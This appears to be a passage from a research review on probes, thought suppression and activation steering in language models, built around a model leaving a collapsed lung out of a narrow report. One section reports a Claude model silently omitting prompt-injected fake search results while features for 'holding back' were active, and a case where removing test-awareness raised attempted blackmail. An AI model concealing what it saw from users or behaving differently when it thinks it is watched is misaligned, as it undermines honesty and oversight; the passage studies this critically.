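Telling a model not to think about something did almost nothing to suppress the thought. In every model, calling the subject irrelevant weakened the thought to below the level produced by simply mentioning it, so an instruction can reduce the effect of its own wording. Gurnee and colleagues compare the failures to the white bear effect, in which people think of a white bear more often when they are trying not to.

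In a third task, the model silently counted the characters in a line, and the results depended even more on the prompt's wording. In Claude Opus 4.5, from 14% to 56% of the top-ranked numbers were correct, depending on the wording.

The researchers who repeated Lindsey's experiment also tried these phrasings, which gave no more control than the original ones. The two measures may track different things. The J-space holds only a small part of a concept vector, so an instruction could change the J-space a lot without changing the cosine similarity much.

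The studies also disagree about how well "don't think" works. Baldelli and colleagues report that Kowalski and colleagues (2026) found the instruction made a concept only as detectable as if the prompt had never mentioned it. Gurnee and colleagues found that it left the concept about as detectable as when the prompt merely mentioned it. Some of this difference probably comes from how they counted. Gurnee and colleagues count a trial as positive if they detect the concept at a single token, even if it is barely present in the rest of the sentence. The models and prompts also differed.

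Gurnee and colleagues tested 40 concepts by telling the model not to think about them. The concept still reached the top five lens words in nearly every trial. In these trials, the lens also showed words beginning with "fail" 93% of the time and "damn" 82% of the time. In the version of the model from before assistant training, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

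Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the trained model registers its own failure. But suppression almost never succeeded, so they had hardly any successes to compare with the failures. They acknowledge that the words could equally be a reaction to the instruction.

### Avoiding a concept takes more than naming it

A model may first have to represent something in order to avoid saying it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model then had to name either the country the sentence was about or a different one. It normally got all 63 items right under both questions.

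Removing the lens direction for the implied concept, here "France", from layers 75% to 92% of the way through the model made it less likely to say "France", whether the task was to name that country or a different one. This is expected if these layers prepare the next word. Removing the direction between 38% and 54% hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when the task was to name a different country, the model wrongly said "France" about five times as often as before.

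So the model needed the earlier representation to avoid the concept but not to name it. The researchers had chosen items on which the model rarely failed, so almost any disturbance might have raised the failure rate. Removing the direction for another country did raise it slightly, but significantly less than removing the direction for France.

### The attentional white bear

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave models an ordinary writing task and told them not to mention a particular concept. They used 17 concepts and 136 requests, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the five versions of one request, with results averaged across all the concepts. Similarity measures how close the text was in meaning to the concept.

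| Added to "Describe an arctic environment." | Texts naming the concept | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| "Include white bear in the description." | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| "Do not mention white bear." | 0% | 0.284 |
| "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." | 0% | 0.282 |
| "Do not mention flowers." | 12.3% | 0.299 |

For each concept, Ramnauth and Scassellati trained linear probes to distinguish sentences about it from similar sentences about something else. They applied the probes to activations from the five versions. With activations averaged over all tokens, the probe score at layer 1 was 0.792 when the prompt forbade the concept and 0.160 when the prompt didn't mention it. They conclude that forbidden concepts remain recoverable from the activations.

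This result is nearly unavoidable because the words "white bear" are in the prompt, so their activations are part of the average. At the concept's own tokens, the score was already 0.802 at layer 0, before any attention head had run, whether the prompt asked for the concept or forbade it. At that layer the activation reflects only which token it is, so the probe is just detecting the words in the prompt. The effect of the prohibition would be a difference between the two prompts, and from layer 8 on, the forbidden concept scored only 0.02 to 0.07 lower than the requested one.

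The indirect prohibition describes a polar bear as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" instead of naming it. In Llama, the probe's score, averaged over tokens and layers, was 0.138 with no instruction, 0.553 with the indirect prohibition and 0.772 with the request to include the concept. The scores followed the same order in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The probe therefore detects more than the exact words. But the description practically defines a polar bear, so it could raise the score by itself. The experiment had no version that asked the model to include such a mammal, so we can't tell whether the prohibition adds anything to the effect of the description.

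The last token of the prompt is a better place to measure, because the model starts its answer from there. At layer 3, where the effect was largest, the probe's score was 0.667 when the prompt forbade the concept and 0.389 when the prompt didn't mention it. However, prompts that asked for the concept scored 0.366, slightly lower than prompts that didn't mention it, which makes little sense if the probe measures how active the concept is.

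Word order is a simpler explanation. In early layers, the last token may mostly reflect the words just before it. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" ends with other words. The indirect prohibition, which scored 0.604, also ends with its description. In deeper layers, the effect of forbidding the concept shrank, while the score stayed high when the concept was requested. This suggests that a forbidden concept is weaker than a requested one by the time the model starts its answer.

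Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured attention to the concept's tokens. On average, it was slightly lower when the prompt forbade the concept than when it asked for it. Some heads in the middle layers attended more under the prohibition, most strongly head 4 in layer 14, whose attention weight on those tokens was 0.068 higher. Word order could also explain this, since a head that favours recent tokens would attend more to a word at the end of the prompt.

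They also compared this head's attention with its attention when the prompt forbade something unrelated, and the difference was 0.053. But this comparison seems to use only seven cases, presumably because most prompts about flowers don't contain the words "white bear". Its p-value was about 0.006, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so about six of them would reach that level by chance. The same head ranked first in both comparisons, which is mildly encouraging, but the comparisons are not independent because both used the same kind of prohibition prompt.

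The remaining evidence is that the forbidden concept leaks into the text. In matched comparisons, texts written under a direct prohibition were 0.012 more similar to the concept than texts written without one. But the prohibition on flowers raised the similarity to white bears by 0.024, about twice as much, so much of the apparent leakage may come from adding any prohibition. The zeros in the table may also be misleading, because Ramnauth and Scassellati removed texts that named the concept from their analyses of the two prohibitions. Only 375 and 380 of 408 texts remained, so the model may sometimes have disobeyed.

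Ramnauth and Scassellati show that a concept remains detectable when the prompt forbids it, but their study gives little reason to think that the prohibition is the cause. They also do not claim that forbidding a concept makes it stronger than asking for it.

### When the instruction never names the finding

In the copying experiments, the concept came entirely from the instruction. With "Work up the nodule," the collapsed lung is in the findings and the instruction never mentions it, so attention heads can't be picking up its name from the instruction. In the paired-question experiments, the name of a property mostly stayed out of the J-space when the question didn't ask for it. The white bear results therefore don't show that a model doing a nodule work-up is silently thinking about the lung.

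A test from the 2026 replication comes a little closer, because the concept was part of what the model was doing. Two Qwen3 models had to deliberately give wrong answers to certain questions and hide it, while a probe measured signs of deception. Adding "the concept of deception is irrelevant to this task" did not lower the probe's score at any layer tested. Calling a concept irrelevant apparently does not remove it when the model is using it, although this instruction names the concept too.

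Shin's strict instruction, "do not mention anything else", forbids the collapsed lung without naming it. A model could obey by recognising that "anything else" includes the collapsed lung and avoiding it, or by writing about the nodule and never retrieving the other finding. If the model avoids the collapsed lung, removing that concept from the earlier layers might make the model mention it, as removing "France" did. If it never retrieves the finding, the removal should make no difference. The comparison isn't exact, because the country question forced the model to name a country, and "France" was the obvious one. A report on the nodule doesn't call for any mention of a collapsed lung, so the finding could stay out after the removal even if the model had been avoiding it.

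## Are unreported signals still represented inside the model?

A model that doesn't mention the collapsed lung may be avoiding it or may never have retrieved it, depending on what its activations contain when it writes the answer. Researchers using probes have often found information that a model has but doesn't report. In most of these studies, however, the model got something wrong, whereas Shin's models did a narrow task well and left out the rest. A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the model has recognised.

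### Impossible questions

The cotangent of −540° is undefined, and the Python expression (1).startswith("1") causes an error because numbers have no startswith method. Language models sometimes answer "0" and "True" to these questions. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested whether models register that a question is impossible before they answer it. They gave 11 models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, impossible maths and code questions paired with similar questions that had an answer.

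The activations for answerable questions differ from each other mostly in topic and format, so Du and Hu first removed the 100 directions in which these activations varied most. The direction for impossibility is the difference between the averages of what remains:

d = (μ_impossible − μ_answerable) / |μ_impossible − μ_answerable|

They then scored new questions by how closely the remaining part of their activations pointed along d. The AUC is the probability that a random impossible question scores higher than a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC averaged 0.939 across 22 combinations of model and subject and was never below 0.841. Difficulty can't explain this, because the same method separated hard questions from easy ones with an AUC of only 0.61.

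The models got some of the impossible questions right by pointing out the problem, and a direction that worked only on those would not show anything hidden. In a later part of the study, Mistral 7B noticed the problem in 27 of 50 impossible code questions. If the direction had picked out those 27 perfectly and done no better than chance on the other 23, the AUC would have been

(27 × 1 + 23 × 0.5) / 50 = 0.77

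The actual figures were all higher, so at least in Mistral, the direction must also have picked out many questions that the model answered anyway.

### Recognition without refusal

Du and Hu suspected that the models represent the problem but don't connect it to the mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests. They extracted the usual refusal direction, which is the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and compared it with d. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087. The angle was similar in models before instruction training, which suggests that this training did not separate the two directions.

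The two directions are probably less separate than 0.087 suggests, because Du and Hu calculated that figure after removing the 100 main directions. In the full activations, which later layers read, the average was 0.240 and the highest value was 0.781. The refusal direction alone separated impossible maths questions from answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.834. Du and Hu attribute this overlap to shared topic and format, which is plausible, but a later layer that reads the refusal direction would still receive some information about impossibility.

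Refusal may also be the wrong comparison, since pointing out that a cotangent is undefined isn't refusing to help. Du and Hu therefore computed another direction, from impossible questions where the model noticed the problem to ones it answered anyway. Its cosine similarity with d averaged 0.40. This partial alignment is better evidence than the refusal comparison that recognising the problem and reporting it are loosely connected.

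They also steered four models along d, adding it to the residual stream at the last token each time the model generated a new one. This made Mistral 7B object that answerable code questions were invalid in 2.1% of cases at the two lowest strengths, 12.5% at the next and 35.4% at the highest, while a random direction had almost no effect. Subtracting d made Mistral answer impossible questions that it normally objected to. It answered them more often than with a random direction, by 38 percentage points in maths and 44 in code.

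The other models were less consistent. Qwen3 14B responded strongly on code but only weakly on maths. Strong steering often made the models produce garbled text, and the effect was weaker for questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer. Du and Hu relied on language models to label most responses, although they reviewed uncertain cases themselves.

Still, the Mistral results are good evidence that d affects what the model does. They don't show that strengthening d gets the model to object to impossible questions it had previously answered, because the main test added d only to answerable questions and subtracted it only from impossible questions that the model had handled correctly. A coarser test on 16 models did measure whether steering reduced false answers, with better results in maths and code than on passages, but Du and Hu treat it only as supporting evidence.

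### Right answers that the model does not give

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) trained two probes on the activations at the last token before the answer, one to predict the right option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. If the first probe is right more often than the model, the activations contain information about the right answer that the model didn't use. The table shows each model's accuracy and the first probe's gain over it in percentage points.

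| Benchmark | Subject | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age | Stereotypes about age | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU STEM | Science and maths | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

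The gap was large for misconceptions and stereotypes and almost absent for factual knowledge. In about half of the BBQ questions, the text doesn't say who did something, so the right answer is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in only 13–27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38–51%. Park and colleagues suggest that models tend to give a definite answer even when they encode that the text doesn't support one.

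The probe had an advantage, though, because it was trained on the benchmark's own answers. It could learn that "undetermined" is often right, or that cautious answers score well on TruthfulQA. No similar pattern would help with school science, where the probe gained almost nothing. The large gaps may therefore partly reflect patterns the probe learned from the benchmark, and not only the information the model represented about each question.

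The probes in *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) had the same advantage. The paper sorted requests into eight categories by whether a model would have to look something up, calculate something or change something, such as a booking. Probes identified the category 92.5–94.8% of the time, and the same models did substantially worse when asked to name it. But the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models saw four examples. Some labels also followed special rules, such as counting "Find a hotel" as only looking for information, even if the user might want to book one.

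Letter counting shows more clearly where an answer might get lost. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter appears in a word, such as "p" in "apple". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. Yet probes could read letter counts from the early and middle layers, even for words the probes hadn't been trained on.

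To find out which components helped, Datta and colleagues measured Δ, the logit of the right count minus the average logit of the two main alternatives. They patched activations from a clean prompt into a prompt with a different word or letter, and calculated

restored = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

A negative value means the patched component pushes the model away from the right count. The feed-forward networks in the last two layers had negative values, as did some attention heads in the last layer. Datta and colleagues conclude that late layers suppress an answer the model has already computed.

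A general bias towards "1" could produce a similar pattern in the Gemma and Qwen models, which gave that answer most of the time. A late layer that always favoured "1" would make 2 and 3 less likely whenever one of them was right. This fits the Llama models less well, because they spread their answers over all three numbers. The patching also used only prompts where Δ_clean was positive, meaning the model already leaned towards the right count. The patching therefore shows that some components work against the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of why the model usually fails.

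### What models overlook in pictures

A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, and a language model, which reads those vectors along with the text. *Hidden in plain sight: VLMs overlook their visual representations* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on six visual tasks, including matching a point in one picture to the corresponding point in another. The models often performed close to chance, although their vision encoders contained the information needed. When Fu and colleagues probed the visual representations at every layer, accuracy was similar to that of the encoder alone. They conclude that the language model is the bottleneck, because it receives the visual information but doesn't use it well.

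*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a similar result for 83 cases in which changing the picture rarely changed the answer. Probes trained on the vision encoders of six models distinguished the changed pictures from the originals with 72–79% accuracy. The paper subtracts how often the answer changed from the probe's accuracy and gets a gap of 66 to 71 points. That figure is too high, because a probe at chance would be right half the time. A model that never changed its answer would therefore have a gap of 50 points even if its encoder carried no information about the change.

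Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied what happens after the encoder in three models and 12 benchmarks. They could read the evidence for the right answer from middle layers, but it had little effect on the output until the last layers. Swapping activations between runs changed the answer only when they swapped activations from late layers. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved accuracy in several model families without further training by highlighting the parts of the picture that the deeper layers treated as evidence. So some of the overlooked information was in a form the models could use.

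In all of these studies, the model overlooked information it was asked about. The studies show that a model can encode information without using it, but they don't show that a narrow instruction causes this.

### Details that nobody asked about

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested a case much closer to that of the collapsed lung. They showed three vision-language models a picture and asked questions such as "Is there a bicycle in the image? Reply in one word". They then trained probes to detect things the question hadn't mentioned, such as whether there was a person in the picture. They trained some probes on the activations where the model generated its answer, and others on the logits alone. The table shows how often each probe was right about the person, where guessing would give 50%.

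| What the probe reads | Qwen3-VL 8B | LLaVA 7B | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the best layer | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| Several hundred of the highest logits | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| About 70 of the highest logits | 73% | 84% | 76% |
| Only the logits for "yes" and "no" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Details of a picture that the question doesn't ask about can therefore reach the position where the model answers, and even affect the logits of words that the model is very unlikely to choose. The effect on the "yes" and "no" logits was too small to reveal the person. Fedzechkina and colleagues are mainly concerned about privacy, because someone who can see enough logits could learn things that the answer doesn't state. Many companies provide only the 20 highest logits for each answer, and probes limited to these were right about the person 58–62% of the time at best.

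Some of the 94% accuracy may come from the question rather than the image. If a question asks about a skateboard and the answer is "yes", the picture probably also contains a person. Results were weaker on artificial scenes of coloured blocks and spheres, which largely avoid this problem. For four properties of the background objects, such as colour and size, accuracy ranged from 56% to 87%, where guessing would again give 50%. These results are weaker than Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest when they describe the activations as revealing nearly everything about a scene. The probes estimated the number of background objects fairly well, with an average error of 0.60 to 0.73, compared with 2.00 for the baseline. But this information may also have come from the question, which used just enough words to identify one object and so needed more words for a crowded scene.

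This is still good evidence that information outside a narrow question can reach the answer position. The experiment can't show how the narrow question affected that information, because the models were never asked an open question for comparison. They were also asked for one-word answers, which left no room for a warning like the one a nodule work-up could include.

### The search results that Claude left out

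Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a safety report published with the model, describes a test in which an early version recognised something in its search results but didn't mention it, despite having every opportunity to do so. An AI tester played the user and asked Claude what it would most like to look up. Claude searched for recent interpretability research, and the tester returned fake news stories saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team during a scandal. Claude left them out of its reply and wrote cheerfully that the field was making progress.

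Anthropic examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features that researchers can try to interpret from the texts that activate them. A feature for prompt injection was active on the fake stories. Features for ignoring prompt injections and for holding back one's true thoughts were active before and during the reply. Gurnee and colleagues later applied the J-lens inside the fake stories and found words such as "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". When the user asked whether Claude had seen the results, the lens showed "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure".

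Anthropic thinks the likely cause was training that taught Claude to ignore suspicious search results. Anthropic found the same pattern in other transcripts from training, including one where Claude silently ignored an injected instruction to write in capital letters. That makes training a more plausible cause than the user's question, which was open and friendly. The system prompt may also have contributed, because it told Claude that the user wouldn't see the search results.

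The evidence is fairly persuasive because two methods agree and the signal was present both in the search results and just before the answer. But a feature's name is an interpretation, and "holding back" may describe how the behaviour looks to a reader better than what caused it. Gurnee and colleagues used ablation to test for cause and effect in only one of their case studies of this kind, which concerned blackmail. When they removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the rate of attempted blackmail rose from 0% to 7%. A similar test on the fake news would be to remove the signal for prompt injection and check whether Claude then reported the stories.

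### What a probe has to beat

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is visible in the model's answer. In one experiment, models wrote logical conclusions, and probes on their activations seemed to predict which conclusions were correct. As a control, they trained a second classifier on ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For a model with 4 billion parameters, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The visible features worked well because the models often failed by writing fragments, which can be recognized from the text alone.

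To remove this clue, they had models say whether a given conclusion followed from some premises, with "yes" or "no" as the only answers. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, said "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were wrong. A probe could still tell right from wrong with an AUC of 0.964. It looked like a clear case of hidden knowledge, until Villuri and colleagues checked the logits. The model's preference for "yes" is a single number:

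m = logit("yes") − logit("no")

This number had an AUC of 0.887 without a probe. It tended to be higher for right conclusions than for wrong ones, but it was positive for all of them, so the model always output "yes". Raising the threshold from zero to about 2.9 increased accuracy from 50% to 81% on types of argument not used to choose the threshold. Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to about 0.01.

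Part of the probe's success also came from the conclusions themselves, since some were implausible regardless of the premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817. For wrong conclusions that used the same words as the right ones but swapped who did what, the AUC fell from 0.915 to 0.592, so the probe did depend on the reasoning in those cases.

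They therefore designed a task where the answer alone doesn't reveal whether it is true. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes moves such as three units left and two up, and the model has to judge whether a claim about where the ant ends up is true. Each false position is the true endpoint of some other path, so true and false claims contain the same positions. A probe given only the claim scored exactly 0.500.

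| Path | Logits (AUC) | Probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 4–6 moves | 0.54 | 0.58 |

On short paths, the activations contained some information that the logits didn't. On long paths, the probe found almost nothing, presumably because the model hadn't computed the ant's position. The long-path result is reassuring because it shows that a well-controlled probe doesn't always find hidden knowledge. It also shows that a model can answer wrongly because it never computed the right answer.

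Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, shows how much depends on the baseline. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid five ingredients in recipes and asked whether a probe could predict, before the model wrote a recipe, which ones it would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. But the model left out some ingredients almost always and others rarely, so one could do well by making the same prediction for an ingredient in every dish. The average accuracy of that strategy was

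(81 + 73 + 94 + 72 + 67) / 5 = 77.4%

for garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The probe gained only 6.4 points, nearly all of them from soy sauce and sugar. When the model was simply asked which ingredients it would use, its answers predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, better than any probe.

The probed recipes apparently came from a model that didn't follow the rule, because it left out garlic only 19% of the time, while the trained models avoided all five ingredients in about 90% of dishes. If so, the probe may have detected only which ingredients a dish needs, such as sugar in a cake or soy sauce in a stir-fry, rather than a learned rule.

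A probe can also detect a signal almost perfectly without predicting what the model will do. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) put a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems. In all five model variants they tested, a probe detected whether the context contained an error with an AUC above 0.98. The same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. Goel and colleagues describe the models as knowing about the error without saying so. However, the probe may have detected only that one number didn't fit the others, which doesn't show that the model had identified it as a mistake it should correct.

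### Where the signals were lost

The table shows where the signal was probably lost in each of these cases, and whether a narrow task caused the loss.

| Case | Where the signal was found | Probable point of loss | Did a narrow task cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible questions | Just before the answer | After reaching the answer position | No |
| Multiple-choice questions | Just before the answer | After reaching the answer position | No |
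| Letter counting | Early and middle layers | In the last layers | No |
| Logic questions | Answer position and logits | At the final choice between "yes" and "no" | No, though wording mattered |
| Overlooked visual evidence | Vision encoder and middle layers | On the way to the answer, or after arriving | No |
| Unrequested details in pictures | Answer position and logits | At the final choice of one word | Yes, by design |
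| Fake search results | Search results and just before the answer | After reaching the answer position | No, probably training |

Most of the signals were lost late, but this partly reflects how researchers chose their cases. Studies of hidden knowledge usually start from a signal that a probe can find, so they leave out failures where the model encoded nothing. Villuri's long paths are an exception.

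The logic questions suggest one way a narrow instruction could cause an omission. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, wording and answer format. Accuracy depended mostly on how far the preference for "yes" or "no" was from a neutral threshold, while the model's ability to rank right conclusions above wrong ones changed much less. "Work up the nodule" might similarly raise the threshold for mentioning anything else. The collapsed lung would then make a warning more likely, but not enough to reach the threshold. This remains a guess, because a forced choice between two words is much simpler than deciding what belongs in a report.

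None of these studies probed the same off-task signal under both a narrow and an open instruction. Waldis's study comes close, because its models still encoded grammar while answering a question about letters, but grammar isn't something a report leaves out. The chest scan would make a better test.

### An experiment on the collapsed lung

The probe has to read activations at the positions where the model produces its answer. Success at the word "pneumothorax" in the prompt would prove nothing about the omission, because the probe might be detecting only the word, as the white bear probes did. And if the instruction comes after the findings, the activations at that word are the same whether or not the model goes on to mention the pneumothorax.

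One could do the experiment on an open model as follows:

1. Write several hundred descriptions of scans, each with a nodule. Make two versions of every description, one stating that there is a large pneumothorax and the other that there is none.
2. Put the open instruction after each description, then do the same with the narrow one. Check that the model usually reports the collapsed lung under the first and usually leaves it out under the second.
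3. Run everything again, but start every answer with the same prepared sentences about the nodule. Save the activations at the last token of the prompt and at the end of each sentence.
4. Train a probe on the runs with the open instruction to tell which patients have a collapsed lung. Test it on both kinds of run, using descriptions with new wording.
5. Train a separate probe on the runs with the narrow instruction and test it in the same way.

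Both versions contain the word "pneumothorax", so the probe can't succeed just by detecting that word in the prompt. It could still learn to detect "large" or "none", so the test descriptions need different wording. Because every run uses the same prepared sentences, any information about the lung must come from the description. If the model wrote its own answer to the open instruction, it would normally mention the collapsed lung, and the probe could then detect the finding from the model's own words.

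The end of a sentence is a natural place to look for an unreported signal, because the model selects its next subject there. A model might not represent the lung at the start of its answer, and attend to the findings again only after describing the nodule.

Suppose the probe works at these positions under the open instruction. The results under the narrow one would then point to different explanations:

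| Result under the narrow instruction | Probable explanation |
|---|---|
| Both probes fail at every layer | Attention heads did not carry the finding to the answer |
| Both work in middle layers but fail later | The finding arrived and later layers removed it |
| Both work up to the last layer | The finding arrived but did not change the output enough |
| Only the separately trained probe works | The finding arrived in a different form |

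Half of the patients have a collapsed lung, so guessing, or always giving the same answer, is right 50% of the time. Another comparison is needed, with the model's logits for words such as "pneumothorax", "urgent" and "also". If those logits are higher for patients with a collapsed lung, even though the model never outputs the words, then the omission resembles Qwen's constant "yes" and the signal can be found without a probe.

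The second comparison is with a harmless detail, such as an old healed rib fracture. Fedzechkina's results suggest that many details of an input reach the answer position whether or not they matter. If a probe detects the fracture as easily as the collapsed lung, the activations may just contain a rough summary of the scan. It would be stronger evidence that the model has recognised an emergency if a probe trained on collapsed lungs and widened aortas also detected free air under the diaphragm, but not the fracture.

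It would also help to use a model that mentions the lung in only some of its nodule work-ups, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. If the probe's score before the mention is higher in the answers that mention the lung than in the others, the signal is probably related to what the model reports. If the scores are the same, the probe may, like Goel's, be detecting something in the input that doesn't determine the output.

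A probe would most likely find the collapsed lung at the answer position, but less easily than under the open instruction. Unrequested details of pictures reached that position even when the model could reply with only one word, and Waldis's probes could still read grammar there after the question changed, though less accurately. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because the collapsed lung might be represented in a form that a linear probe can't read, or only at a token that nobody tested.

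## Can steering change what gets reported?

If a probe found the collapsed lung at the answer position, researchers could change the activations to see whether the model then reports it. The two main ways to do this while a model runs are adding a direction to the residual stream and making attention heads attend more to chosen words. Most of this work tries to make models follow instructions more closely, which is almost the opposite of getting a model to mention something the instruction left out.

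### A direction for following instructions

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict, before it answers, whether it will follow an instruction. They combined 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé, with five types of instruction, such as avoiding certain words or ending with a set sentence. They trained a linear probe on activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the answer would comply.

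The probe's AUC was between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks in four models, but it fell to between 0.50 and 0.56 on a type of instruction the probe had not been trained on. Training on a wider set of 25 types didn't help, so the probe did not find a general direction for following instructions.

It may not have found one for particular instructions either. Some types were easier than others, and one model, Phi-3, followed one of the five types every time. If the score covers all five types together, a probe could do well on new tasks just by recognising the type of instruction. This would also explain why it fails on new types.

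Heo and colleagues steered the models by adding the direction given by the probe's weights to the activation at the end of the prompt. This raised the share of answers that followed the instruction by 2 to 6 percentage points, for example from 58% to 64% in Mistral 7B, without lowering the quality of the answers. Steering in random directions lowered the share in all four models. The gains are small, perhaps partly because Heo and colleagues steered in the last layer. Almost nothing comes after that layer, so a change at the end of the prompt can affect little beyond the first word of the answer.

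### Directions for particular constraints

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed a separate direction for each instruction. They gave a model the same request with and without an instruction, such as answering in lowercase, and averaged the difference in activations at the last token over many requests:

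v = average of (h with the instruction − h without it)

h′ = h + c·u, where u = v / |v| and c = z̄ − h·u

Here z̄ is the average of h·u on prompts that contain the instruction. If that average is 12 and h·u is 5 for the current activation, the method adds 7 along u. The further the current value is from the average, the more the method adds.

When given no written instruction, four models met the format constraints about 10% of the time by chance without steering and about 30% of the time with it. As the strength of a steering direction for brevity rose from 0 to 40, Phi-3's film plot gradually shrank from 324 words to 23. Steering could not make a model end with a particular sentence, because the sentence differed from prompt to prompt and averaging across prompts removed it.

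Stolfo and colleagues found that steering with the direction for "do not include this word" made the word more likely, so they subtracted the direction for including the word instead. A direction from "do not mention the pneumothorax" might therefore make a model mention one. That wouldn't count as recovering the finding, because the word would have come from the instruction.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, repeated the format tests and compared steering with simply writing the instruction in the prompt. They first measured how a written instruction changes the activations of the answer, and found that it changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Their own method imitates this by computing a separate strength for each token:

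h′ = h + α · λ(h) · z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The direction z and the numbers w and b come from training on answers that followed the instruction. The table shows how often each model met the constraint with steering at a single layer.

| Model | Written instruction | Stolfo's steering | Token-specific steering | Token-specific steering and written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 73% | 29% | 63% | 90% |
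| Gemma 2 2B | 67% | 39% | 55% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 20% | 63% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86% | 31% | 66% | 93% |

The comparison slightly favours the written instruction, because some constraints include a detail that a single steering direction can't encode, such as the number of sections. Without those constraints, token-specific steering beat the written instruction in two of the four models. Combining steering with the written instruction worked best, though it made the answers somewhat less coherent in three of the models. *RealControlBench* now includes a similar test of steering without a written instruction.

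Steering can also produce the right behaviour through a different computation from the one an instruction produces. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered Llama 3.2 3B towards flattery at one layer, its activations there were further from those under a written instruction than they were without steering. Later layers partly corrected this. So even if steering made a model behave as though it had received the open instruction, it might not be doing the same computation.

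### Reweighting attention

The other approach leaves the residual stream alone and changes the attention weights. A user highlights part of the prompt, and the software multiplies the weight on each token j by a factor m_j, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

weight′(i, j) = m_j · weight(i, j) / Σ_k m_k · weight(i, k)

As *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out, this is the same as adding log m_j to the score before the softmax. Three well-known methods differ mainly in how they choose the factor:

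- PASTA, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, multiplies everything outside the highlighted text by 0.01. It does this only in selected heads, usually 50 to 150 of them.
- SpotLight, from Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, sets a target share of attention for the highlighted text. In any head below the target, it multiplies the weight on that text by the target divided by the current share.
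- InstABoost, from Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, multiplies the weight on the highlighted text by the same factor in every head.

Suppose that, as the model writes its answer, one head puts 10% of its attention on "work up the nodule", 40% on the sentence about the nodule, 20% on the sentence about the collapsed lung and 30% on everything else. The table shows how the methods would change these percentages.

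| | Instruction | Nodule | Collapsed lung | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| SpotLight on the instruction, target 30% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| InstABoost on the instruction, factor 10 | 52.6% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| PASTA on the instruction | 91.7% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| PASTA on the collapsed lung | 0.5% | 1.9% | 96.2% | 1.4% |

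SpotLight reaches 25% instead of 30% because rescaling reverses part of the increase. Highlighting the instruction also reduces this head's attention to the nodule and the collapsed lung by the same proportion, so any preference for the nodule has to come from what later layers do with the stronger instruction.

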